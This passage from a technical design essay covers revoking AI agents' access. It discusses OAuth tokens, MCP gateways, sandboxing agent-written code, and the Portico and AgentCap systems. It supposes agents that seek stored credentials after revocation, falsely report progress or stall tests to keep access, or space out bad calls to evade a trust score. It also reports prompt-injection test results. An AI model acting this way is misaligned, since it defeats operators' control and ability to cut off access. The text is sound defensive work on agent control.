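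The exchange in step 4 follows *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. A server presents a token it has received and gets a new one for a service behind it. Under the standard, this is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. An authorization server may revoke both together, but the standard doesn't require it. The gateway can't revoke the second token, because a client may revoke only its own tokens and this one belongs to the shop's server. An exchange can also produce a refresh token, for work that must continue after the original credential has expired.

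The gateway should revoke the refresh token before the access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommend it for access tokens. Revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if the server can revoke access tokens. Revoking an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and its holder can then get a new access token within seconds. A success response doesn't prove that the token was revoked, because the server gives the same response for a token it doesn't recognize. If the server returns HTTP 503 (unavailable), the gateway must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

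### How long the exposure can last

A resource server can avoid most of the delay between a token's revocation and its rejection by asking the issuer whether the token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a request in which the resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which returns an `active` field set to true or false. This also works for self-contained tokens. The resource server may cache the answer to reduce traffic, but a revoked token then continues to work until the cached answer expires.

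In the example, suppose the authorization server issued the original token at minute 0 with a 60-minute lifetime. The shop exchanged it at minute 9 for another 60-minute token, and the gateway revoked the original at minute 10.

| Token | How the accepting server checks it | Time it still works after minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, expires at minute 60 | Signature and expiry only | 50 minutes |
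| Exchanged, expires at minute 69 | Signature and expiry only | 59 minutes |
| Original | Introspection, cached for 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| Exchanged, if the issuer revokes it with the original | Introspection, cached for 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| Exchanged, if the issuer does not | Introspection, cached for 30 seconds | 59 minutes |

Introspection doesn't help in the last row because the authorization server still considers the exchanged token active. The general formula is:

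```
exposure(token)  = min(issued + lifetime - revoked, delay)
longest exposure = the largest exposure of any token from the session
```

Here `revoked` is the time the gateway revoked the session's access, and `delay` is the longest the accepting server can take to detect that this particular token is no longer valid. With cached introspection, `delay` is the cache time. If the server never detects it, `delay` is infinite and only the expiry time counts. A negative result means the token had already expired. Many servers also accept tokens for a short time after expiry, in case their clocks differ from the issuer's, and this adds to the first term.

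An operator designing the system doesn't know when a cut will come. The worst case is a token issued just before the cut, which stays exposed for `min(lifetime, delay)`.

The worst case assumes that nobody can get new tokens after the cut. If a refresh token survives, the exposure lasts until someone revokes that token or it expires. Exchanging tokens can also extend the exposure. Jones and colleagues leave the validity criteria to each type of token and deployment, so a second authorization server might check only the signature and expiry of the token it receives. Someone could then trade the revoked original just before it expires at minute 60 and get a token that lasts until almost minute 120. After *k* such trades, the exposure approaches (*k* + 1) × lifetime − age, where age is how old the original was at revocation. The exposure is almost 110 minutes after one trade and almost 170 after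 two.

### Stolen integration tokens in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which store customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for websites. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June and stolen the tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

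*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the data theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse. A notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce to invalidate their old tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that it didn't mention any theft.

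On 9 August the intruder used a separate set of Drift tokens, for its email integration, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens in response. The intruder also searched the Salesforce data for passwords and cloud access keys, which would have kept working after the revocation. Larsen and colleagues therefore told customers to replace any secrets they found in that data.

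The company Context offered a workspace in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 an intruder broke into its cloud servers, and Context then shut down the servers and the product. In April it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Context's *Security Update* (2026) explains that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product every permission it asked for. Vercel (2026) said the compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations.

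Context dates the theft to before the shutdown but doesn't say when the token was used, so it isn't clear whether the token still worked after the shutdown. Closing the servers would not have revoked it. An agent service that shuts down, or a gateway that ends a session, still has to revoke its tokens at each issuer.

### Remedies and current MCP rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies to MCP over HTTP and makes implementing authorization optional. Its list of underlying standards doesn't include revocation, introspection or token exchange. Servers and issuers can agree to add these, but a gateway can't assume they have.

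| Remedy | Current MCP rules | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway keeps all upstream tokens | Require a separate upstream token and forbid passing on the client's | Copies outside the gateway |
| Short token lifetimes | Recommended | Up to one lifetime |
| Introspection | Not listed | The cache time |
| Tokens bound to the gateway's key | Not listed | None after the gateway deletes the key, if servers check for it |
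| Pushed revocation events | Not listed | The delivery delay |

### Keeping upstream tokens at the gateway

The most useful remedy is never to give an agent an upstream token. The agent's client presents a credential meant for the gateway, and the gateway attaches the shop's token when it forwards the call. After the cut, the gateway stops attaching the token, which may be valid for another 50 minutes, but none of the three agents has a copy.

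MCP already bans token passthrough, the forwarding of a client's token to another service. A gateway acts as an MCP server to the agent's client, so it must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. To call another service, it must use a separate token from that service's issuer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). One reason for the ban, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that a client with a token for the downstream service can call that service directly and avoid the intermediary's checks. An agent with such a token could bypass the membrane in the same way.

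A proxy that only relays network traffic, without acting as an MCP server, arguably falls outside the ban. But the client would then hold the shop's token itself, so the proxy wouldn't be suitable for revoking a session.

A tool might still return a token to the agent in its result, for instance to let the agent upload a file. The gateway's catalog should list the token's field as a handle so that the agent gets an alias instead, or the operator should block the tool. Local MCP servers can also expose credentials, because under the Model Context Protocol they should take them from their environment. An agent that can run commands under the same user account may be able to read those credentials, so the gateway should start local servers under a separate account or in a container.

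The gateway also needs a policy on whether sessions share an OAuth grant. If all of the user's conversations depend on one refresh token for the shop, revoking it ends shop access in every conversation. Revoking one session's access token might do the same, since Lodderstedt and colleagues let the authorization server revoke the refresh token along with it. A separate grant for each session avoids this, but the user may have to approve the shop again in every conversation. With a shared grant, the gateway can stop using the ended session's token and revoke the grant only if there are signs of theft.

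For a grant that belongs to one session, the gateway's procedure could be:

```
function end_tokens(session):
    session.may_use_tokens = false
    for each grant belonging to session:
        revoke(grant.refresh_token)
        revoke(grant.access_token)
        # retry either request if the issuer is unavailable

function on_refresh_reply(session, new_tokens):
    if not session.may_use_tokens:
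        revoke(new_tokens)
    else:
        store(new_tokens)
```

The second function handles a token refresh that was already under way when the session was cut off. Without it, the gateway could store a new token for a session that no longer exists.

Some sessions don't need a refresh token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says the protocol's July 2026 revision clarifies how clients can request refresh tokens, and it expects long-running agent work to make these requests more common. If access should end with the conversation, the gateway can leave out the `offline_access` scope, which requests a refresh token, although the authorization server may issue one anyway.

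An agent's access tends to grow during a session. When a call needs a permission that the current token lacks, MCP advises the client to request a new token that combines the old and new permissions. The token in use when the membrane is revoked may allow much more than the first one did. A gateway could limit this growth by keeping a separate token for rarely used permissions such as payment.

A serious drawback of custody is that it gathers tokens in one place. In both incidents, the intruders found many customers' tokens together. How far to trust the gateway with tokens is a question for later, but the other remedies also reduce the damage if someone steals one from it.

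### Short lifetimes and live checks

If an access token lasts five minutes, a copy that leaks just before access is cut works for at most five minutes, provided its holder can't refresh or exchange it. An hour of continuous work then takes twelve access tokens instead of one. Jones and colleagues use an even shorter lifetime, one minute, in their example token for a backend service. But the shop's authorization server sets the lifetime, so the gateway can request short-lived tokens but can't require them.

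Short access token lifetimes would have helped little in the Drift case, because the intruder had the refresh tokens too. The Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are applications that can't keep a secret. Each refresh returns a new refresh token and retires the old one. If a thief and the rightful client both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and can alert the issuer. But if the client has stopped refreshing because its session has ended, there is no second attempt, and the thief can keep refreshing. The gateway therefore has to revoke the refresh token even when the issuer rotates it.

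Introspection reduces the exposure without shortening token lifetimes, but only if the shop's own server performs it. The gateway can't do it for the shop, because the dangerous calls are those that bypass the gateway. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn off caching entirely. A shop could compromise by caching the issuer's answers for browsing but asking the issuer again before every purchase.

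### Binding tokens to a key

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* ties access and refresh tokens to a key pair, so a stolen token is useless without the private key, as with Niyikiza's tokens for agents. The client adds a signed proof to each request, and the server checks it against the public key named in the token.

Binding tokens to a key also lets the gateway revoke access without help from the issuer. The gateway can create a separate key pair for each session and delete the private key when it cuts off the session. Every token bound to that key, including the refresh token, then stops working before it expires, so `delay` in the formula falls to almost zero for those tokens. The gateway must keep the key away from its token store, because a thief who takes both can sign proofs too.

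Deleting the gateway's key doesn't affect a token that the shop obtains by exchange, because that token isn't bound to the key. The method also works only if the shop's server supports it, and MCP's rules currently tell clients to send ordinary bearer tokens. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a related format that would cover MCP, but it is an individual's draft with no official standing.

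### Pushing revocation events

The resource server could also be notified of a revocation. In 2013 Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that no standard existed for coordinating immediate revocation between the authorization server and the resource server. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework now provides a general channel for such notifications. A resource server subscribes to events from an issuer, which sends them as signed messages or lets the subscriber poll for them. One of the defined events is session revocation.

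In the basket example, the shop's authorization server would send this event to the shop's MCP server and to the warehouse. Each would then refuse the tokens it associates with the session. Their exposure would fall from 50 and 59 minutes to the time the event takes to arrive, and the servers could still check tokens locally between events.

This works only if the event identifies the right session. An issuer normally tracks the user's login, and an event that named only the login would also stop the user's other conversations. The authorization server would have to record `ses_41` when it issues the token, and the shop would have to pass that identifier on during the exchange. No MCP rule covers either step. If an event is lost, the servers keep accepting the tokens until they expire, so pushed events work best with short token lifetimes.

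## Confining code the agent writes

Keeping tokens at the gateway works only if the agent has no other way to reach a tool server. Many agents now write a short program that makes their tool calls, instead of making them one at a time, so they can reach whatever the program can reach.

### Calling tools from a program

When a model calls tools directly, each result enters its context before the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that fetches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting and attaches it to a customer record. The model has to read the transcript and write it out again for the second tool, which could add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A program that the agent writes can keep the transcript in a variable, pick a few rows out of a 10,000-row spreadsheet, or repeat a call in a loop without going back to the model.

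Tool descriptions take up context too. Anthropic suggests presenting each tool as a file of code that the agent opens only when it needs that tool. In its example this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, though one example is weak evidence of the average saving. In *Code Mode*, Kenton Varda (who also leads Cap'n Proto) and Pai describe a similar system at the network company Cloudflare. They report, without giving measurements, that models handle more tools, and more complex ones, through a programming interface, perhaps because training data contains a lot of real code and few tool calls.

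Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a gateway that uses the technique by default. The gateway offers the agent a single `code` tool, and the agent sends it JavaScript that calls all the other tools. Carey's *Code Mode* introduces an MCP server that uses the technique to fit Cloudflare's entire API into about 1,000 tokens.

Where the program runs matters for revocation. If the host or gateway runs it, each tool call inside the program can pass through the gateway separately, with named arguments to check. If a tool server behind the gateway runs it, the gateway receives one call containing a page of code and can't check the calls inside, as with `execute_sql`. The program should therefore run on the agent's side of the gateway's checks.

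### Network access and stored credentials

If the second sub-agent's program runs as an ordinary process on the user's computer, it can read a shop token from a configuration file and connect to the shop directly, even after the gateway ends the session. An agent might do this without malice, because it got a "revoked" error and looked for another way to finish its task.

Varda and Pai close both routes. They run each program in a new isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript runtime that starts in milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory, and discard the isolate afterward. Inside the isolate, the functions that open network connections only produce errors. The program instead receives "bindings", objects that represent the connected MCP servers. When the program calls a binding, a supervisor outside the isolate adds the access token and forwards the call, so the program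 never has a token to leak.

A binding resembles a membrane's forwarder because the supervisor could refuse calls from an ended session, but Varda and Pai don't discuss revoking bindings. Cloudflare's *Lifecycle* covers only the reverse case, in which the program holding a reference to a remote object signals that it no longer needs the object. An operator can't rely on a misbehaving agent to send that signal.

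### Hardened JavaScript

Inside a program, a basket can be an object with methods instead of a string. Miller designed the membrane for this setting. But ordinary JavaScript doesn't isolate programs from each other well enough. All code in the same environment shares built-in objects, including the one that supplies methods to every array. An agent's program could replace the array method `push` with a version that receives everything the host program pushes onto an array, possibly including tokens.

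Hardened JavaScript is a proposed variant of the language that prevents this, and *SES* is a library that implements it. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask and the smart-contract company Agoric use it to confine other people's code. The host first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the shared built-ins so no program can alter them. It then creates a `Compartment`, an environment with its own global variables. A new compartment has no network access, clock or random number generator. The host must provide anything more as an endowment, an object it gives to the confined code.

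Before passing an object in, the host calls `harden` on it. This freezes the object and everything reachable through its properties, so the recipient can't replace its methods. According to Endo's README, code confined this way can get a capability only as an argument, a return value, a global variable or a module. The membrane depends on this rule.

### A program with two endowments

The host program below gives the second sub-agent's code a wrapped basket and a wrapped browser. The host's own function, `callGateway`, attaches the agent's secret key.

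```js
import 'ses';
lockdown();

let enabled = true;
const call = async (operation, args) => {
  if (!enabled) throw Error('revoked');
  const result = await callGateway(operation, args);
  if (!enabled) throw Error('revoked');
  return harden(result);
};

const makeJob = taskId => harden({
  status: () => call('tasks/get', { taskId }),
});
const basket = harden({
  addItem: sku => call('add_item', { basket_id: 'gw_k3v9', sku }),
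  checkout: async () => {
    const job = await call('checkout', { basket_id: 'gw_k3v9' });
    return makeJob(job.taskId);
  },
});
const browser = harden({
  open: url => call('open_page', { browser_id: 'gw_v5nc', url }),
});

const compartment = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ basket, browser }),
  __options__: true,
});
harden(compartment.globalThis);
compartment.evaluate(agentCode);

function revoke() { enabled = false; }
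```

The agent's code can use `basket` and `browser` but can't access the key or `callGateway`. Checking out gives it a job object that depends on the same `enabled` variable. Freezing the basket doesn't freeze that variable, because `harden` protects only an object's surface. The *SES* documentation illustrates this with a frozen object that still increments a hidden counter, and revocation relies on the same behavior.

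The host should also reject any argument that isn't plain text or a number. If the agent passes an object, reading one of its properties can run the agent's code in the middle of the host's function.

### After revocation

Suppose the agent's program contains the following code when the operator revokes its access:

```js
const later = () => basket.addItem('boots');

const page = browser.open('https://shop.example/socks');

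const stockUp = async () => {
  for (;;) {
    try { await basket.addItem('socks'); } catch {}
  }
};
stockUp();
```

The first line stores a closure, a function that keeps access to the variables around it. The closure and its reference to the basket remain after revocation, so the program can still call `later`, but the call fails with the error "revoked".

The variable `page` holds a promise, an object standing for a result that may not have arrived yet. If the request left before the cut and the reply arrives afterwards, the second check in `call` withholds the reply, but the browser may still have opened the page. A purchase sent at the same moment might also go through. If the reply arrived before the cut, the program keeps the text.

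The loop in `stockUp` can't add any more socks, but it keeps running because it catches every error. Without the `catch`, the first error would have ended it. Before its access was cut, the loop waited for the shop on each pass, which let other work run. Now every call fails immediately, and JavaScript finishes all pending promise work before it handles a timer or a network message, so the loop ties up the whole worker, the process that runs the code.

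An endless loop can also prevent revocation if the switch is in the same worker as the agent's code. A loop that calls `addItem` without waiting for replies may keep sending orders while the instruction to run `revoke` waits in a queue. The gateway's epoch should be the main switch, because the agent's code can't block the gateway's process. The local `enabled` variable can still stop calls early and withhold late replies.

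### Revoking, terminating and deleting

The loop shows why cutting off access and stopping a program are separate actions. Deleting what the program saved is another.

| Action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the wrappers | New tool calls | Running code, and anything it has already read |
| End the worker process | All computation, including endless loops | Saved files, and calls already sent |
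| Delete saved state | Later use of the agent's code and notes | Copies stored elsewhere |

The host should revoke access first, because that prevents further harm, and delete the program's files last, because a program that is still running could write them again.

Saved code can be dangerous even though it contains no capability. Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions for future tasks. Suppose the second sub-agent saves a function called `restock`, which adds boots to whatever `basket` refers to. If a later session loads the file, `restock` acts on that session's basket, using new authority that the operator never revoked. The host should delete or quarantine code from an agent that misbehaved, but notes from one that only crashed may be worth keeping.

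Restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its whole state, can bring back capabilities that have since been revoked. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system for agents that write their own tools. When an agent resumes from a checkpoint, the system restores only the capabilities that are still valid, so earlier revocations stay in force. Registering a new tool also gives the agent no new access to existing resources. All 33 tasks in the paper's main evaluation passed their safety checks, but this result covers the whole system and provides little evidence about checkpoints specifically.

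### Limits of a compartment

All compartments in a worker share one thread and one pool of memory, so an endless loop in one compartment blocks the others. Kowal (2026), in *docs(ses): document Compartment availability and OOM limits*, proposed documenting this limit and two others.

JavaScript's standard doesn't require a program to stop when memory runs out. An agent can therefore fill the memory so that an error interrupts an unrelated function, perhaps one of the host's, and leaves its data half updated. A host that revokes access by changing several records could end up with only some of them changed.

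The other limit concerns timing channels, which reveal a secret through how long an operation takes. For instance, a password check that compares one character at a time takes longer when more of the guess is right. *SES* removes the clock from new compartments, and its documentation claims that code without endowments can't measure time. But Kowal points out that any asynchronous call the code can trigger serves as a rough clock. In the example, the program could count how much work it completes between two replies from `browser.open`. Cloudflare's *Security model* describes a similar defense on its own platform, where the clock stands still while code runs.

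Kowal recommends running suspect code in a separate worker or process, and suggests slowing its messages or padding their timing to weaken timing channels. In the basket example, each sub-agent would get its own worker process. The host could then terminate the second sub-agent's loop without interrupting the first sub-agent, and the operating system could limit each process's memory.

### Endo and AI agents

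Endo comes closest to combining these parts. Its daemon, a background process, hosts guest programs in Hardened JavaScript worker processes. Endo's README mentions plugins and smart contracts as uses, but not AI agents.

Kowal's plan for an Endo agent, *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, outlines a plugin that exchanges messages with a language model and has its own worker. When the model writes code, the plugin would show the user a request to run it. The plan's design and security sections are empty. The project had a development branch named `llm` by March 2026, so work is evidently under way, but there is no sign of a released agent.

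Kowal's work on revocation is further along. *feat(daemon): Reaper*, a change he proposed in February 2026, combines all three actions. When a user deletes the last local name that leads to a capability, the daemon revokes the capability, deletes its saved files and terminates any worker that still holds it. Kowal considers revocation alone sufficient for security, but developers would then have to write elaborate code to handle references that fail without warning. He would rather require programs to tolerate a restart. The daemon restarts affected programs that the user has chosen to keep.

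This would provide the full revocation that Kowal promised on the mailing list, except for a possible gap. In kumavis (2026), *Formula graph design and gc*, an automated review of a design document found that the code disconnects only workers. Other connections that hold a deleted capability stay open, although the daemon has already cancelled the capability.

### Checking code before it runs

A compartment blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes TACIT, a system that rejects unsafe programs before they run. Agents submit code in the programming language Scala to TACIT, which is an MCP server. The compiler tracks capabilities through types, which describe the kind of value each part of a program holds. A function's type also lists the capabilities the function can use.

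TACIT gives out a capability for the duration of one block of code. If it had a basket function that followed this pattern, the stored closure from the earlier example would look like this:

```scala
val later = requestBasket("gw_k3v9"): basket =>
  () => basket.addItem("boots")
```

The compiler rejects this program because the returned function's type would have to mention `basket`, which doesn't exist outside the block. The same check stops the agent from hiding the capability in a list or an outside variable. To make the check reliable, TACIT forbids language features that could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability, such as unchecked type conversions.

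Types also protect secret data. TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper, and the agent can process them only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't send the data anywhere. If the agent prints the wrapper, the user sees the contents but the agent sees asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarize a secret document, and its summary stays wrapped.

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 sets of malicious instructions planted in the files, and added 11 tasks in which the user's own request was malicious. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

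| Model and type of attack | With type checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions (120 trials) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests (11 trials) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, planted instructions (120 trials) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests (11 trials) | 100% | 27.3% |

The benchmark tests exactly the property that the types are meant to guarantee, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. They do show that neither model found a gap in the implementation. On the broader AgentDojo benchmark, TACIT blocked all but one attack.

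Writing Scala didn't make the agents much less capable. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of the problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer service tests, at most 7.93% of programs needed another attempt after the compiler rejected them.

The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends such proofs to types that can exclude a whole kind of capability. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to prove that TACIT's restricted version of Scala delivers the promised safety. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing channels or outside programs the agent starts.

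A TACIT capability expires when its block returns, so an agent can't carry it into its next program. Odersky and colleagues describe no way to revoke it earlier, so a program that orders socks inside the block can continue until the block finishes. A host could add the `enabled` check to the basket's methods without changing their types, because the types describe which capabilities code may hold, not whether they still work. The host would also need to be able to terminate the process, because a block with an endless loop never returns and its capability never expires.

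## Deciding when to revoke

Most of what a session holds has no natural end, unlike a TACIT capability. Some event therefore has to prompt the gateway to raise an epoch, and someone has to report that event truthfully.

### Five triggers

The table lists the events that could reasonably trigger revocation in the gateway design, and who should report each one.

| Trigger | Trusted reporter | If no report arrives |
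|---|---|---|
| The session ends | The host application | Access continues until the session's expiry time |
| Nobody renews a lease | The gateway's own clock | Access ends anyway |
| A subtask finishes | The program that coordinates the agents, or a process that the gateway started | The agent keeps access it no longer needs |
| A person orders it | A signed-in user or operator, through a control outside the chat | Access continues |
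| A detector fires | A monitor that reads the gateway's own records | Misbehavior continues |

The agent's own statement doesn't count for any of them. An agent that wants to keep its access can claim that it hasn't finished, and instructions hidden in a web page can make a well-behaved agent claim the same. Falsely claiming to have finished can also do harm, because finishing one phase may start the next and grant new permissions. But an agent can safely give up one of its own handles.

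The same applies to orders that pass through the model. If the user types "stop" into the chat, what happens next depends on how the model responds. A stop button in the host application can instead send the order straight to the gateway.

A lease is access that expires unless someone renews it. The host should send the renewals, since a misbehaving agent would renew forever. With a two-minute lease and a renewal every 30 seconds, the session keeps its access through three lost renewals in a row. If the host crashes, its agents lose access within two minutes. A shorter lease reduces that delay but makes it more likely that a brief network fault cuts off useful work.

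### Portico's contracts and grants

Subtasks are the hardest of these events to define, because the gateway has to track which access belonged to which subtask. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a research system that does this for coding agents. The title refers to access that an agent still has after the step it was needed for.

Someone writes a task contract before the agent starts. This is the contract for one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, in shortened form. The agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from one source file to another:

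```
at the start:  src/api.py                    read, write
               tests/test_api.py             read, write
on request:    src/serialization.py          read, write
               tests/test_serialization.py   read
closes when:   tests pass, subtask completes or phase ends
forbidden:     notes/packaging.md            read
               requirements.txt              write
               all network hosts
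```

Access beyond the starting set takes three steps. The agent first requests it, which only selects one of the contract's "on request" rules and can't create a new one. If the rule fits the current phase of the task, Portico issues a grant, and the agent finds new handles among its tools at its next step. The agent then uses a handle to read or write the file. Each handle is an opaque reference to a record that Portico keeps, and it works for one task, epoch, resource and type of effect. Before deciding on any request, Portico processes the events that have arrived and closes the grants they end:

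```
function decide(call):
    close every grant whose closing event has arrived
    if a global rule forbids call: refuse
    if call does not fit the current phase: refuse
    if call uses a starting handle: permit
    if call uses a handle from an open grant: permit
    refuse
```

Santos-Grueiro proves by induction that no handle outlives its grant. At the start, only the contract's initial handles work. Later handles come only from grants, and Portico removes closed grants before it considers the next call. The proof assumes that every call goes through Portico, that its catalog describes each tool's effects correctly, and that calls arrive one at a time. (With simultaneous calls, the system has to check the handle again just before the effect happens.)

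Portico trusts test results from processes it launched itself, changes of phase reported by the orchestrator (the program that runs the workflow), and decisions by a signed-in person. If the model writes "subgoal_complete", Portico only logs the words. The model also can't reopen a closed grant by writing text, because reopening one takes a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or a new phase.

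### The timeout example

| The agent's action | Portico's response |
|---|---|
| Starts the task | Offers the API file, its test and a command to run that test |
| Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| Requests `src/serialization.py` | Issues a grant; the handles appear at the next step |
| Reads and edits the file | Permits both |
| Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes its handles |
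| Tries the old handle again | Refuses, because the handle is stale |
| Tries to read the packaging notes again | Refuses, as before |

The agent still remembers the name `src/serialization.py` after the grant closes, but, as with a revoked alias, the name alone opens nothing.

Portico launches the tests, but the agent can influence the result because it writes the code under test and may edit `tests/test_api.py`. An agent that wanted to keep its access to the serialization file could keep the tests from passing. The contract's other closing events limit this, and so would a lease. Santos-Grueiro cites leases, which Gray and Cheriton proposed in 1989 for keeping cached files consistent, as an earlier way to limit how long access lasts.

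The contract names files that exist before the task begins, but `bsk_7` doesn't exist until the shop creates it. The contract would therefore have to describe a kind of resource, such as any basket created in this session, and the alias table would supply the actual handle. A grant for `checkout` could start when the user confirms the total and end when the shop returns a receipt. The gateway receives both events without the agent having to report them.

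### Comparing Portico with a system that never revokes

To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro built a second system that starts with the same access as Portico and issues the same grants at the same moments, but never closes them. In ten runs, both systems completed the task without leaving its permitted scope. The agent then tried to reread a file after the grant for it should have closed. Portico refused all ten attempts, and the other system allowed all ten.

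A separate test used six scripted attempts to use an old handle for a write that was no longer permitted. Portico allowed none of the writes, and the other system allowed all six. The results were the same when a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle for a file write, a change to the version history or a network request.

The test design made these results nearly certain, because the second system has nothing that could refuse the call. They show that Portico's switch works and that, in these tasks, it didn't disrupt the work before closure. The tests don't measure how often agents reuse old access unprompted. They are also small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence.

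Closing grants caused some failures on harder tasks. In one set of trials on real Python projects, Portico's agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, while agents that never lost access completed all 42. Some contracts had closed a grant too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents failed to ask for a new grant. In the main trial on real projects, both systems completed all 14 tasks.

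The approach depends on the contract being right. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the packaging notes to the files available on request, Portico let the agent read them. Eight templates reproduced the structure of 35 of the 36 contracts held back for testing, which suggests that coding tasks have a lot in common. But nobody measured how long a contract takes to write, or whether two people would write the same one.

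It is unclear whether removing closed handles from the agent's list of tools also reduces wasted attempts. In one group of tasks, agents made 67 forbidden proposals under Portico and 84 under a version that enforced the same rules but kept showing a broad menu. In another group, they made 48 under Portico and 39 under the other version. Both versions blocked every forbidden proposal.

### AgentCap's trust score

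A contract can say when a subtask is over, but it can't say when an agent has started to misbehave. For that, AgentCap keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent, in addition to its signed tokens. Suresh and Gao update the score *t* after every outcome:

```
normal outcome:  t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
anomaly:         t becomes t × (1 − 0.3)
```

An anomaly is either a call that the policy engine refused or a completed call that the host application labels as abnormal. With the default starting score of 0.8, three anomalies in a row have this effect:

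| Anomalies | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560 | |
| 2 | 0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392 | The agent loses write access |
| 3 | 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274 | The agent loses all access and goes into a sandbox |

Recovery is much slower. An agent with a score of 0.560 needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. AgentCap's sample banking policy requires at least 0.8 to send money, so one refused call early on could block payments for the rest of a short task.

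The formula also fails to stop an attacker who spaces out bad calls. If an agent makes one bad call after every 79 normal ones, its score never falls below 0.560, so it never loses write access. Someone who only wants to disrupt the work can plant text that provokes three refused calls in a row, which causes AgentCap to shut the agent down.

Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds. The agent went into the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. Each trial included one legitimate request, which always succeeded, but that is little evidence about false alarms in a session of several hundred calls.

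### False alarms in long sessions

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls, independently of one another, and the gateway revokes the session at the first flag. The chance that a harmless session of *n* calls is revoked is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 39% for 500 calls. The table gives the same calculation for other false-positive rates and session lengths.

| False alarms per call | 50 calls | 500 calls | 5,000 calls |
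|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

To cut fewer than 1% of harmless 500-call sessions, the detector could wrongly flag only about one call in 50,000. Most of the sessions it cuts would also be harmless. If it wrongly flags one call in 1,000, and one session in 1,000 misbehaves, the gateway cuts about 393 harmless sessions for each misbehaving one it catches.

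Waiting for several anomalies helps a great deal. At the same 0.1% rate, only 1.4% of 500-call sessions have three or more false alarms, and AgentCap's recovery rule would spare some of those. But that figure assumes false alarms are independent, and they rarely are. If the policy's author forgot to allow a legitimate call, the agent may retry it and be sandboxed after three refusals. Waiting also gives a compromised agent two attempts before it is sandboxed, and the first could empty a bank account.

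Another approach is to check each alarm before acting on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in which simple detectors examine every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If such a second stage dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example, the gateway would wrongly cut off 0.5% of 500-call sessions instead of 39%. However, the agent can keep acting while the second stage runs.

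### Revoking, suspending or removing write access

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the gateway does in response. In the gateway design, it could do any of the following:

| Response | Change at the gateway | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full revocation | End the session and raise its epoch | The user starts a new session, and its agents obtain new handles |
| Suspension | Set the session's status to "suspended" but keep its epoch | The gateway sets the status back to "live", and the old aliases work again |
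| Removing write access | Refuse every operation that the catalog marks as a write | The gateway permits writes again; reading never stopped |

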